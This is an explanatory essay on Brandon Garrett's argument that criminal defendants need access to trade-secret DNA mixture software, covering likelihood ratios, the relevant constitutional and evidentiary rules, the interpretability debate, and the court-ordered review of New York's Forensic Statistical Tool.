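# Brandon Garrett on Trade Secrets and Defense Access to Forensic Software

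## What is DNA mixture software, and what do its makers keep secret?

Crime laboratories often find DNA from several people in a single sample, such as a swab from a door handle or the grip of a gun. Many laboratories now interpret these DNA mixtures by probabilistic genotyping, in which a computer program calculates how strongly the mixture supports the claim that a given person contributed to it. Prosecutors in the United States present the results to juries. But the makers of the programs have often refused or restricted access to the source code, the human-readable instructions that make up a program, because they regard it as a trade secret. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, argues that people accused of crimes must still be able to examine the software.

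Garrett directs Duke's Wilson Center for Science and Justice and has long studied how faulty forensic evidence contributes to wrongful convictions. He wrote about large-scale data and the rights of the accused in *Big Data and Due Process* (2014), the constitutional rules for crime-laboratory evidence in "Constitutional Regulation of Forensic Evidence" (2016), and error across forensic science in his book *Autopsy of a Crime Lab* (2021). With Cynthia Rudin, a Duke computer scientist, he wrote the articles "Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics" (2023) and *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024). The second describes DNA mixture programs as one of the "black box" systems used in criminal justice, whose workings are kept secret or are too complex for people to understand. In 2025 he published an article, "Artificial Intelligence and Procedural Due Process", and a book, *Defending Due Process*. According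 to Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), he and Rudin are now writing about governments' failure to test such systems for reliability.

### Why mixed DNA is hard to read

A forensic DNA test examines only about twenty places in the genome, called markers. At each marker, a short stretch of DNA repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. These variants are called alleles. Everyone inherits one allele per marker from each parent, and the two may be identical. The laboratory copies the DNA millions of times, sorts the copies by length and produces a chart of peaks. The position of a peak identifies the allele, and its height roughly indicates the amount of DNA. When a sample contains plenty of DNA from one person, the chart has one or two peaks per marker, and different laboratories reach the same profile.

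In a mixture, everyone's peaks appear on the same chart. Suppose two people contributed equal amounts of DNA and one marker shows alleles A, B, C and D. One person could be AB and the other CD, or the pairs could be AC and BD, or AD and BC, and the chart doesn't show which is right. In casework, nobody knows the true number of contributors either. When two contributors share an allele, their DNA adds up to a single peak, so three people can look like two. Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that analysts may underestimate the number of contributors for this reason, especially when the contributors are relatives.

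When a sample contains very little DNA, only a few cells' worth, the copying process may miss an allele altogether, which forensic scientists call drop-out, or a stray allele may appear, which they call drop-in. Copying also produces "stutter", small false peaks that usually sit one repeat away from a real allele and can be as tall as the real peaks of someone who left little DNA. In degraded samples, the DNA molecules have broken into pieces, and the signal from longer alleles weakens first. Two tests of the same weak sample can therefore produce different charts.

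These difficulties grew as the tests became more sensitive. Butler (2024) recounts in *History of DNA Mixture Interpretation* that laboratories mostly examined visible bloodstains and sexual assault evidence in the first decade of forensic DNA work. One Spanish laboratory found mixtures in fewer than 7 percent of its profiles between 1997 and 2000. Analysts can now get a profile from a few skin cells left on a touched object, which several people have often handled. American laboratories commonly used a statistic for mixtures called the combined probability of inclusion, which gives the share of the population whom an analyst could not rule out as contributors. It was unsuitable for these newer samples because it is valid only if every allele of every contributor has been detected.

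### What the software does

Before the program runs, the analyst sets a threshold below which a peak counts as noise, estimates how many people contributed and, with some programs, removes peaks that look like artifacts. The program then considers combinations of genotypes (pairs of alleles) that those people might have had. It calculates how probable the observed chart would be under each combination, using a statistical model of drop-out, stutter and similar effects. Combinations that make the chart more probable get more weight, whereas older methods only ruled each combination in or out. There are usually too many combinations to check them all, so some programs take a random walk of thousands of steps through them, spending more steps on those that fit best. Finally, the program compares the weighted genotypes with the suspect's profile, takes account of how common each allele is in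 the population, and reports a likelihood ratio.

Discrete programs, the simpler kind, account only for which alleles appear. Continuous programs also use peak heights, so they draw more information from the same chart.

TrueAllele is a continuous program from Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company whose chief executive, Mark Perlin, created it. STRmix, also continuous, came out of New Zealand's Institute of Environmental Science and Research. The Forensic Technology Center of Excellence lists John Buckleton and Jo-Anne Bright among its developers. A public laboratory, the DNA laboratory of New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, made the Forensic Statistical Tool, a discrete program. The city stopped using the tool after a court-ordered disclosure of its code raised doubts about its accuracy.

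### What a likelihood ratio means

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the DNA result if the person contributed, divided by its probability if an unknown person did instead:

LR = Pr(E | H1) / Pr(E | H2)

Here E is the DNA result, H1 is the proposition that the person contributed, and H2 is the alternative. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the person contributed, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

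A simplified, invented example shows how the number depends on the model. One person left the sample. At one marker, the chart shows only allele A, which makes up 10 percent of the alleles in the population. The suspect has alleles A and B. Each copy of an allele independently fails to appear with probability d, and there is no contamination.

If the suspect left the DNA, then A appeared and B dropped out, which has probability d(1 − d). If an unknown person left it, there are two possibilities. One percent of people (0.1 × 0.1) carry A twice, and their sample shows A unless both copies fail, which gives 1 − d². Another 18 percent (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) carry A together with some other allele, and that other allele must have dropped out, which again has probability d(1 − d). The result is:

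LR = d(1 − d) / [0.01(1 − d²) + 0.18d(1 − d)]

At d = 0.01 the ratio is about 0.84, weak evidence against the suspect's presence. At d = 0.30 it is about 4.5, evidence for it. The ratio crosses 1 at a drop-out probability of roughly 0.012. Only this setting inside the program differs between the two results, not the sample or the suspect. Ratios from independent markers multiply, so three markers like this one would give about 0.59 at d = 0.01 and about 90 at d = 0.30.

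Real programs use many markers, and the continuous ones also model peak heights. This reduces the room for error in one respect, because if A's peak were very tall, a total loss of B would be unlikely, and the model would take this into account. But modeling peak heights also involves additional choices about how to build the model.

Those choices can matter a great deal. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a federal case in which STRmix and TrueAllele analyzed the same item. Both results favored the view that the defendant had not contributed, but the ratio for that view was 24 from STRmix and between 1.2 million and 16.7 million from TrueAllele. On the verbal scale that the US Justice Department adopted in 2018, a ratio of 24 is "limited support" and anything over a million is "very strong support". Thompson traced the gap to differences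 in modeling, thresholds and estimated mixture proportions, among other things. Cybergenetics, TrueAllele's vendor, disputes his account. Its *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket Hat Case* stresses that both programs pointed to exclusion and says that STRmix had only 24 peaks to work with, whereas TrueAllele used all the data at 21 markers. It adds that changing STRmix's peak threshold moved the ratio across 12 orders of magnitude. This is an argument for TrueAllele's approach, but it also confirms that the choice of threshold can greatly change the result.

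Such a number cannot be checked against a correct answer. A laboratory can know for certain who contributed to a test sample, but Butler and colleagues say that people assign the ratio rather than measure it. The ratio also depends on the question asked. In a textbook exercise they cite, the same data from two markers gave a ratio of 4,143 when the analyst assumed that the victim's DNA was present, but only 8 when the alternative source was the suspect's brother. Even an identical question can produce slightly different figures because, as the Federal Judicial Center points out, a repeat analysis runs new random simulations.

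A likelihood ratio is also not the probability that the suspect contributed DNA. To calculate that probability, a juror needs a starting estimate based on the rest of the evidence. If the other evidence put the odds that the suspect was the source at 1 to 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 would raise them to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9 percent. People who hear "a thousand times more probable" easily take it to mean near certainty, a common mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy. The ratio also doesn't show how or when the DNA got onto an object, since a handshake can carry one person's cells to something that only the other person touched.

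### Four kinds of access

A defendant who wants to check a result can ask for several things, and a vendor may offer one and refuse another.

The published method is the easiest part to get. The developers of TrueAllele and STRmix have described their statistical models in scientific journals, and Cybergenetics also holds US patents, on applications dating back to 2001. A statistician can use these publications to judge a model's assumptions, such as how it handles drop-out, but they do not show how programmers turned the equations into working software.

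Validation data are the records of tests on samples whose true contributors are known. Developers run some of these tests, and each laboratory runs its own before using a program in casework. Most laboratories do not publish their data, and Butler and colleagues concluded that the public material lacks the detail an outsider needs to judge how reliable the practice is. Several laboratories offered to show the NIST team their studies in private. The team declined, reasoning that the public would then have to trust NIST's authors instead of the laboratories.

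A defense expert with a working copy of the program can rerun the case with a different number of contributors or another threshold, and can test the software on known samples. But the expert cannot read the program. Ram (2018) explains in *Innovating Criminal Justice* that an installed program consists of object code, strings of ones and zeros that few programmers can interpret.

A reviewer who has the source code can trace how the program arrives at its figures and compare the code with the published method. Vendors guard the source code most closely, though not all to the same degree. STRmix's owner permits inspection on its own terms, and anyone can read the code of EuroForMix, another continuous program.

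### Trade secret claims

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it secret. A patent holder, by contrast, must describe the invention publicly and in return gets exclusive rights for a limited time. A company can patent its general method and keep its code as a trade secret. Trade secret protection has no fixed term, but it ends once the information becomes public.

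In most trade secret disputes, a company sues someone for taking its information, but in a criminal case the vendor is usually not a party. The defense asks the court to order disclosure, and the vendor, or the prosecution relying on the vendor's position, objects that disclosure would destroy a business asset. When a court in Fairfax County, Virginia, ordered the release of TrueAllele's source code in a prosecution begun in 2019, Cybergenetics sent a lawyer to ask the judge to reconsider, and described the code as a proprietary trade secret. The commercial worry is understandable, since laboratories pay for these programs, rivals sell competing ones, and a leak cannot be undone.

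The usual answer to that worry is a protective order, in which a court lets named people see confidential material but forbids them to share it. Vendors have not always accepted this. Ram describes the California case of Billy Ray Johnson, who was sentenced in 2015 to life without parole for a series of sexual assaults and burglaries, based largely on TrueAllele's analysis of DNA from three crime scenes. Johnson's lawyer offered to sign a protective order, but Perlin still refused to show the code, which the prosecutors had never seen either. The judge treated the trade secret as a privilege, found that the defense had not shown enough to overcome it, and admitted the DNA results.

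Ram doubts that developers need this secrecy to invest in such software. She argues that government is the main buyer and could reward developers through grants, prizes or contract terms, and require disclosure in exchange.

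## Why does Garrett say defendants need more than the software's result?

A jury hears a likelihood ratio as a single number, and a defendant who has only that number can do little except deny it. In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin argue that this is unfair and unnecessary. They say black boxes do worse in practice than systems people can understand, because their errors stay hidden. Yet police and courts increasingly rely on black boxes, and judges have mostly accepted them, perhaps because they believe black boxes are more accurate. The Constitution and the rules of evidence entitle defendants to test the evidence against them. If the government gains nothing from a black box, it has no good reason to restrict those rights, so Garrett and Rudin conclude that it should have to justify any black box it wants to use in a criminal case.

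The legal part of this argument could hold even if the claim about accuracy were wrong, since a defendant might have a right to examine even a highly accurate program. But judges who refuse access often weigh it against a loss they fear, and Garrett and Rudin want to persuade them that there would be no loss.

### The legal grounds

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must give the defense material evidence that favors the accused. Later rulings extended the duty to evidence that undermines a prosecution witness and to evidence held by the police and other government actors. The duty applies even when the defense has not asked for the evidence. Garrett and Rudin conclude that if an expert presents a program's result, the defense should also get what it needs to challenge the expert or the calculation. Applying *Brady* to source code is difficult because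 nobody knows whether the code contains anything favorable until someone has read it, and the prosecutors may never have had it, as in Billy Ray Johnson's case. Courts also tend to enforce *Brady* only after a conviction, when the defendant is trying to overturn it.

Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure suits a request for code better because it requires prosecutors to disclose the results of scientific tests, along with documents and objects material to preparing the defense, whether or not they are favorable. On Garrett and Rudin's reading, the rule should cover how the software works as well as the ratio it reports. But it applies only in federal court and only to things the government possesses or controls, which again may leave out a private vendor's code. State courts, which hear most criminal cases, vary in their practice, and some have denied defendants even the analyst's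 bench notes.

The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, and the Supreme Court has applied it to forensic analysts. Garrett and Rudin argue that cross-examination means little if the expert cannot say which factors produced the software's result. But the right covers only "testimonial" statements, roughly those made for use in a prosecution, and it is unsettled whether a machine's output counts as testimonial. If it doesn't, the defense may be able to question the analyst who ran the program without gaining any right to inspect the program.

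Defendants also have a right to effective counsel. The Supreme Court said in *Hinton v. Alabama* (2014) that in some cases the only reasonable defense strategy is to consult or call an expert. For DNA software, the expert would need money and access to check the result, and courts sometimes refuse poor defendants the money. However, the right helps defendants get the code only indirectly. A defendant who invokes this right after a conviction must show that the lawyer performed badly and that this affected the outcome, and a lawyer who asked for the code and was refused has not obviously performed badly.

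Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is probably the most useful of these grounds, because it places the burden on the prosecution. Together with the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, it makes judges responsible for keeping unreliable expert evidence from the jury. Most states follow a similar approach, while some keep the older *Frye* test, which requires that the relevant scientists generally accept a method. Garrett's lecture slides, *AI, Due Process, and Scientific Evidence* (2025), reproduce the changes to Rule 702 that took effect in December 2023. The party offering the expert must now show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony comes from reliable methods and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the facts of the case. The drafting committee added that judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate.

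Garrett and Rudin stress that the software must be applied reliably in the particular case. A program that works well on average may still have failed on the sample in question. This is a concern with DNA mixtures because the ratio depends heavily on the analyst's settings. Still, Rule 702 does not entitle anyone to source code. If the prosecutor fails to show reliability, the judge excludes the testimony, but a judge may decide that validation studies are enough to show it.

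They also invoke the Equal Protection Clause, though less confidently, and accept that courts may not yet be receptive to such claims. A defendant must prove that the government discriminated on purpose, which is nearly impossible if nobody can see whether a program takes race into account.

All these rights are weaker in practice because most cases end in plea bargains, often before the defense has seen much evidence. In one New Jersey case, police used facial recognition to identify Francisco Arteaga as a robbery suspect. According to Duke Law, he won an order for information about the system and defended the order on appeal, but spent nearly four years in pretrial detention. Garrett quotes him as saying he then settled because he had children to go home to.

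### Why source code may not be enough

Garrett and Rudin call a system interpretable, or a glass box, if a person can see which factors it used in a particular case and how it combined them. One of their examples is a checklist for pretrial release decisions in New Mexico. A defendant who is 22 or younger gets 2 points, one who already had a pending charge gets 3, and other items bring the maximum to 13. A defense lawyer can check each entry, notice a wrong age or a conviction that never happened, and redo the sum. The lawyer can also see that the current charge does not affect the score.

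Garrett and Rudin call a system explainable if it comes with an after-the-fact account of what it may have done. They distrust these accounts because different methods of producing them often disagree, and because they tend to be wrong in close cases, where people most need them. Garrett's slides include a photograph of a husky with two heat maps, one for the answer "husky" and one for the answer "flute", which are supposed to mark the parts of the image that an AI system relied on. Garrett and Rudin say such maps often look the same whether the answer is right or wrong, because they only highlight edges in the picture.

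Transparency means sharing the formula or code, and where necessary the data, so that outsiders can test the system. A system can be transparent without being interpretable if its owner publishes a formula that nobody can follow. A company could also make its system interpretable by showing each defendant how it reached a score, but withhold the full model so that no one could measure how often the model errs.

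Garrett and Rudin regard code review under a protective order as valuable but second best. A New Jersey appeals court ordered such a review of TrueAllele in *State v. Pickett* (2021). An expert who reads the code learns how the program would treat samples in general. With an interpretable system, the defense could follow how the software reached its conclusion about the sample in the case, and a lawyer could question the prosecution's witness about that reasoning.

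It is less clear what this distinction means for DNA software. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* separates algorithms that are black boxes because of trade secrets from those that are because of their computational complexity. DNA mixture programs belong mainly to the first group. According to *From understanding to justifying*, an article on AI-based forensic evidence, these programs gained acceptance partly because statisticians know exactly what every parameter in the equation represents. Garrett and Rudin say that New York's Forensic Statistical Tool was uninterpretable because the city refused to disclose its code, not because of its design.

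Disclosure would therefore achieve more with a continuous program than with a neural network, an AI model whose layered calculations are very hard for people to follow. But a lawyer still could not retrace the program's thousands of random steps by hand, as they could with a checklist. A report listing the weight the program gave to each combination of genotypes would come closer to what Garrett and Rudin have in mind, because an expert could then see which explanations of the chart produced the ratio.

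Their use of the terms doesn't make clear how much they would demand. Their examples of glass box systems include free, open-source software for DNA mixtures. By their definitions, publishing the code makes such a program transparent but not necessarily interpretable. Vendors could keep their current programs and disclose the code if openness is enough, but some laboratories might have to change programs if programs must also be interpretable.

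### Does secrecy make the software more accurate?

Much of the evidence for the accuracy claim comes from predicting whether people will be arrested again. Courts in Wisconsin and in Broward County, Florida, have used COMPAS, a commercial program that takes up to 137 inputs and whose formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues used a machine learning algorithm, which searches past cases for patterns, to produce a much simpler rule. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of three conditions holds:

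- the person has more than three prior crimes;
- the person is male and 18 to 20 years old;
- the person is 21 to 23 years old and has two or three prior crimes.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Garrett and Rudin report that this rule was as accurate as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid separately matched COMPAS's accuracy using only two factors, so the result does not depend on Rudin's laboratory alone.

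Garrett and Rudin also cite a 2019 study of image classification that Rudin co-authored. In it, an interpretable neural network performed as well as black box systems and showed the basis for its classifications, such as the bright red cap of a red-bellied woodpecker. Garrett and Rudin accept that neural networks are the best technique for images, sound and large bodies of text, but argue that these networks need not be black boxes. For data that fit in a table, such as ages and numbers of convictions, they say most modern methods are about equally accurate.

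A theory by Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr may explain why. Whether a person gets arrested again depends heavily on chance. When an outcome does, many different formulas predict it about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. *Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black Box Counterparts?* describes a serious argument for black boxes, which is that reality is complicated and, with large samples, predictions generally improve as modelers add subtler effects, even though the model becomes harder to read.

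Garrett and Rudin (2023), in *Interpretable algorithmic forensics*, name DNA mixture interpretation among the fields to which their argument applies, but the re-arrest results are weak support for that. The developers of a DNA mixture program base its model mainly on what they know about how DNA behaves in the laboratory, rather than on a formula that a computer found in past cases. Chance affects the peaks on a chart, but the chart still holds a great deal of usable information. Discrete programs are easier to follow, but they ignore the part of that information that lies in the peak heights. Simplicity may therefore reduce accuracy with DNA even though it does not when predicting arrests. Accuracy also has to be tested differently, because researchers can wait two years and count how many predictions of re-arrest came true, but nobody can look up the correct likelihood ratio for a crime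 scene sample.

The open-source programs are better evidence because they do the same job as the commercial ones. Garrett and Rudin point to LRmix Studio, which anyone can download, but it is a discrete program, and they don't compare its accuracy with that of TrueAllele or STRmix. EuroForMix would have been a stronger example because it is open-source and, like those two commercial programs, continuous. Such programs prove that people can write DNA mixture software without keeping the code secret, but only measured comparisons can show whether it works as well as the commercial software.

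A narrower version of the claim holds even without this evidence. Concealing a program's code does not make it more accurate, because the program gives the same output whether or not a defense expert has read the code. But concealment can let mistakes last. Garrett and Rudin recount that the FBI used faulty calculations for more than fifteen years to determine the strength of matches in the national DNA database. The errors were simple arithmetic, but outsiders could not catch them because the FBI had not published the statistics. In Broward County, officials apparently spent years using the wrong COMPAS score, one intended for parole instead of pretrial release.

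### The case for trade secrets

A vendor can accept all of this and still argue that the program would not exist without secrecy. Developing this kind of software takes years, and a company that cannot keep competitors from copying its code may never recover the cost. A Pennsylvania appeals court accepted this reasoning in 2012 in *Commonwealth v. Foley*, a case about TrueAllele, saying that "it would not be possible to market" the software if people could get it for free. The product has clearly met a demand, since more than 100 law enforcement or state laboratories in the United States use probabilistic genotyping, according to the National Academies. Garrett and Rudin grant that creating a market for a product that serves the public could be a worthy goal, and that companies might find open systems harder to sell.

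One reply to the objection in *Foley* is that the defense does not need the software to be published. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, whose work Garrett and Rudin cite, argues that companies can disclose proprietary methods under seal and that no established privilege lets them refuse. This answers most of the objection, because a sealed review by one expert does not make the software available to everyone for free.

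Ram goes further by proposing grants, prizes and contract terms that would reward developers without relying on secrecy at all. Eli Siems, Katherine Strandburg and Nicholas Vincent question whether the present arrangement produces good software. They observe in a 2022 article, which Garrett and Rudin quote, that judges let developers rely on laboratory tests that compare inputs with outputs, although these tests aren't designed to uncover coding errors.

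Garrett and Rudin also see no reason for government to support a company's profits unless its product has proved better than interpretable alternatives. For DNA software, this argument depends on how commercial programs compare with those alternatives. If a commercial program performs better on difficult mixtures, a laboratory has a good reason to buy it, though it could still require disclosure in exchange, as Ram suggests.

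### What they want the law to require

Garrett and Rudin propose a strong presumption that any AI used in a criminal case must be interpretable. To overcome it, the government would have to show something like a compelling state interest, a very demanding standard in American constitutional law. Garrett and Rudin say that judges now often presume the opposite and make the defense show why it needs access.

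Garrett and Rudin also want legislation, because courts have enforced existing rights unevenly. It would require interpretable systems for most police uses that could help to convict someone, even if the system only supplies a lead and prosecutors never mention it at trial. Technical guidance for validating DNA software already exists, including a national standard from 2020, but they want the law to require validation. They also oppose trade secret exemptions and regard the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, a bill in Congress that would remove those exemptions, as an important starting place.

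They allow two exceptions. National security might justify keeping parts of a model from the public, though independent researchers should still vet it under suitable safeguards. Courts could also accept a future black box with after-the-fact explanations if it was shown to perform far better and the government met a high burden in explaining why an interpretable model could not do the job. The second exception matters for the dispute over DNA software because it gives vendors a way to win by producing evidence.

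Garrett thinks a statute that requires only validation would not be enough. He cites the First Step Act of 2018, in which Congress ordered a new tool for assessing the risk that federal prisoners would reoffend. The law called for outside researchers to vet the design and for annual validation, but it did not require the tool to be interpretable. The developers did not justify key choices, such as where to draw the line between risk levels, and later disclosed that they had found design errors. The episode could also support validation, since the developers did eventually find the errors.

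In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin call validation extremely important but say they focus on interpretability. They gave independent testing more prominence in May 2024, when they and five other scholars answered a request for comments from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. In that submission, *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights*, Garrett, Carriquiry and colleagues (2024) ask that outside researchers get access to code, software, training data and test data. They say those researchers should check whether the same data and code give the same result, whether other users of the system reach the same answer, and whether the findings hold up on new data. Courts should then hear how much the results vary and how often the system errs. The submission covers predictive AI and expressly excludes large language models, the technology behind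 chatbots.

This demand is easier to reconcile with trade secrets than a demand for open code. Garrett and colleagues take no position on whether the public should be able to see a system, and they say independent researchers can test one that stays closed to everyone else. In a lecture that November, *AI, Rule 702, and Criminal Justice*, Garrett (2024) added that the testers should be independent of the developer and use realistic materials.

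Garrett makes testing part of the constitutional claim in his 2025 article on procedural due process. The government must give people notice and an opportunity to be heard before it takes away their liberty or property. Garrett argues that this opportunity must be fuller when the basis for the decision is less reliable. A judge who doesn't know how often a system errs under realistic conditions can't tell how much opportunity a defendant is due. Garrett told Duke Law that governments could have avoided "a lot of pain and suffering and expense" by testing their systems in advance.

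## Can testing show that the software works without a look at its code?

Mark Perlin, the creator of TrueAllele, argues in *Innovation and Transparency for Reliable Forensic Software* (2022) that scientists find out whether a program is reliable by running it on data, and that source code is "entirely irrelevant to scientific testing". Reading all of TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines of code might not reveal how often the program implicates the wrong person, but tests on samples from known contributors measure this. Perlin counts 42 validation studies of TrueAllele, eight of them peer-reviewed, and says that defense experts can test the program for free. He calls requests for the code a "gambit" by lawyers who find the program's reliability hard to attack, though he adds that Cybergenetics has shown the code to defendants under suitable protective orders.

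*From understanding to justifying* defends computational reliabilism, a related philosophical position. It holds that people are justified in believing a program's output if they have good reason to think the program is reliable, even if nobody can explain how it reached that output. Most people trust weather forecasts this way. The article applies the idea to AI that compares faces and voices. DNA software looks like an easier case, since statisticians already understand its models.

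But reliabilism requires more than a good test score. The article describes a 2016 algorithm that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of about 95 percent. It says this result doesn't justify trusting the algorithm, because no scientific theory connects faces with crime. Trust also depends, in the article's account, on how well a program is designed, coded and maintained, which outsiders can hardly judge without the code or the developer's records.

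### The Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool is the best-documented example of what outsiders can learn with and without the code. In August 2010, a man on a bicycle shot at someone in Brooklyn and fled, leaving the bicycle behind. Police swabbed the handlebars, and the city's laboratory found two DNA mixtures, each apparently from three people. There was so little DNA that the laboratory copied it through 31 cycles instead of the usual 28, which produces about eight times as much DNA but also magnifies drop-out and drop-in. The tool gave a likelihood ratio of 972,000 for Jaquan Collins's presence in one mixture and 19.4 for the other.

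Collins's lawyers did not have the source code, but a judge had ordered the laboratory to give them its validation data. Dwyer (2015), in *People v Collins*, the ruling that excluded the results, describes what the defense experts found:

- The tool estimated drop-out from the total amount of DNA in a sample, which the laboratory's measurement could get wrong by 30 percent or more. Most other programs use peak heights.
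- The laboratory had measured drop-out in clean samples, although time and weather degrade DNA at crime scenes.
- When the measured drop-out rates did not fall on the straight line that the developers expected, they adjusted the numbers.
- Only three Asian people had contributed to the test mixtures, and one of them appeared in 60.
- Outsiders could not run the tool with a different number of contributors.

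The prosecution replied that the tool was designed to understate its ratios, and an expert from the Netherlands Forensic Institute considered it reliable. Judge Mark Dwyer excluded the evidence under New York's *Frye* test because the relevant scientists did not generally accept the tool. He did not decide which side was right about its reliability. He announced the decision in November 2014, long before any defense expert saw the code.

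In a federal gun case against Kevin Johnson, police had found two guns in his former girlfriend's apartment, and the tool gave ratios of 156 and 66 million for his DNA on them. In June 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the city to show the defense the code under a protective order. According to Pacific Standard's *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases*, the defense expert Nathaniel Adams found that the program dropped data from its calculations without necessarily alerting the user. He wrote that its correctness "should be seriously questioned". The medical examiner's office called his criticisms stylistic and said the tool gave reliable results. Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence days before the hearing on whether to admit it, and Johnson later pleaded guilty.

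In October 2017, Caproni lifted the protective order at the request of the news organization ProPublica, which published the code. The medical examiner's office did not oppose the request, but its general counsel told the judge that the office would continue to defend the tool, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

### How much did the hidden function matter?

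The function that Adams found removes a marker from the calculation if the alleles detected at that marker make up at least 97 percent of all its alleles in any of four reference populations. Such a marker usually provides little information, because about 94 percent of people in that population (0.97 × 0.97) have only alleles that were detected in the sample. For the other 6 percent, the marker is evidence that they did not contribute to the sample, and the program discards it.

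Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, including Adams and two defense lawyers, measured the effect in the 2019 paper *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*. They ran the published code with the function on and off, using 439 mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study. The function removed data in 104 of them, or 23.7 percent. It changed the verbal label attached to the ratio, such as "moderate" or "strong" support, in 36 of 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed to the mixture. Three of these people went from a ratio above 1 to a ratio below 1, and one went the other way.

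The group then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, making 28,000 comparisons. They conclude that the function skewed the results toward including innocent people. Their evidence is a plot of all four ratios that the tool calculates, one for each reference population. But the laboratory reports only the lowest ratio, and the table of labels based on it shows more mixed results. With the function on, 43 comparisons moved toward inclusion and 73 toward exclusion. The number of people wrongly given a ratio above 1 was 23 either way, though nine of them had a ratio above 10 with the function on, compared with five with it off.

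The published measurements support the claim that the function discarded usable evidence, sometimes to an innocent person's disadvantage, and that no defendant could tell when it had done so. This is weaker than the claim in The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), which reports that the review revealed a serious flaw that tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

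The laboratory's handling of the change was a more serious problem. Eugene Lien, a technical leader there, said in an affidavit that soon after casework began in 2011 the staff found a mathematical problem that could skew results. They took the program offline, rewrote parts of it and ran a "performance check" before using it again. They did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission that had approved the tool. Matthews and colleagues trace the data-dropping function to this rewrite. If they are right, the validation study covered a different version of the program from the one that produced evidence in about 1,350 cases.

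The laboratory could have caught this by running the new version on the same 439 mixtures, because the ratios would have changed in many of them. But outsiders didn't know about the rewrite, so they had no reason to demand a new test, and a test alone would not have identified the cause.

### Did the review end the tool's use?

Garrett and Rudin write that the court-ordered disclosure revealed concerns about accuracy and that the city "subsequently discontinued" the software. That order of events is roughly right, but it doesn't prove that the disclosure led the city to drop the software. The laboratory told its clients in September 2016, three months after Caproni's order, that it would switch to STRmix on January 1, 2017. ProPublica reports that the office attributed the switch to changing FBI standards and said the tool had no deficiencies. Adams's review and Dwyer's ruling in Collins's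 case may each have influenced the decision, but there is no direct evidence that either did.

Garrett and Rudin also overstate a second ruling by Dwyer. According to FindLaw's copy of *People v. Thompson*, he excluded the tool's results in three more gun cases in October 2017 and published his reasons in September 2019. He wrote that people convicted with the tool's help might still want to challenge the tool on appeal and that his opinion should be available to them. Garrett and Rudin say he suggested that any convictions resulting from the software should be reviewed. Dwyer also conceded that most New York trial judges disagreed with him, and he called his own Collins opinion "essentially a dead letter". He again excluded the results because the tool lacked general acceptance, not because of Adams's findings. The opinion describes the cases as they stood in October 2017 and still treats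 the tool as closed to outside scientists.

Garrett and Rudin quote this opinion as saying that estimates of "an incorrect conclusion" exceed 50 percent when a mixture has four or more contributors. In context, the figure measures how often analysts miscount the contributors, not how often the software implicates the wrong person. The tool's creators co-wrote the study that Dwyer cites for the figure.

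Higher courts later gave Dwyer's doubts some support. According to New York Appellate Digest's *A Frye Hearing Should Have Been Held* (2020), the state's highest court ruled that March that a trial judge should have held a hearing on the tool, although the error was harmless. The Digest's *Frye Hearing Should Have Been Held to Determine the Admissibility of DNA* (2020) reports that in June an appeals court reversed a conviction and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had admitted the tool's results without such a hearing.

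### What the tests cover

A validation study supports a result only if it included samples like the one in the case. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded that STRmix and TrueAllele appeared reliable for mixtures of three people if the minor contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the intact DNA and the sample contained enough DNA for the method. Outside that range, the council wanted more evidence. It also noted that the developers had done most of the studies, and it knew of no independent group that had compared the programs.

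Perlin co-wrote seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies he lists, which supports the complaint about independence. The list does go beyond the council's range, though, with a 2015 study of mixtures from up to five people and a 2020 study of mixtures from up to ten. These studies are relevant evidence, and a developer can run a sound test, but a developer has less reason than a rival or a defense expert to look for samples on which the program fails.

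*When algorithms testify*, a review article by Primorac, Primorac and Bozhinovski (2026), repeats that probabilistic genotyping is not yet well validated outside certain ranges, but it cites Garrett for this and so adds no independent support to his case.

Laboratories also have to decide how far to go beyond their test data. Chun (2023), in *People v Burrus*, describes a hearing about DNA from under the fingernail of a woman killed in 1980. The Forensic Statistical Tool gave a ratio of 476 million in favor of the defendant's DNA being present. The defense objected that the sample contained only 19 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, less than the validation covered. Craig O'Connor, an assistant director at the laboratory, said its tests of the extra-cycle method had included samples as small as 6.25 picograms. He acknowledged that the laboratory had extrapolated its lower limits for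 mixtures, and said scientists typically do this because they cannot test every possible value.

John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, and the statistician James Curran testified for the prosecution at that hearing, while Adams and Jeanna Matthews testified for the defense. Buckleton and Curran had already responded to the controversy over the dropped data in a 2020 paper, *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*.

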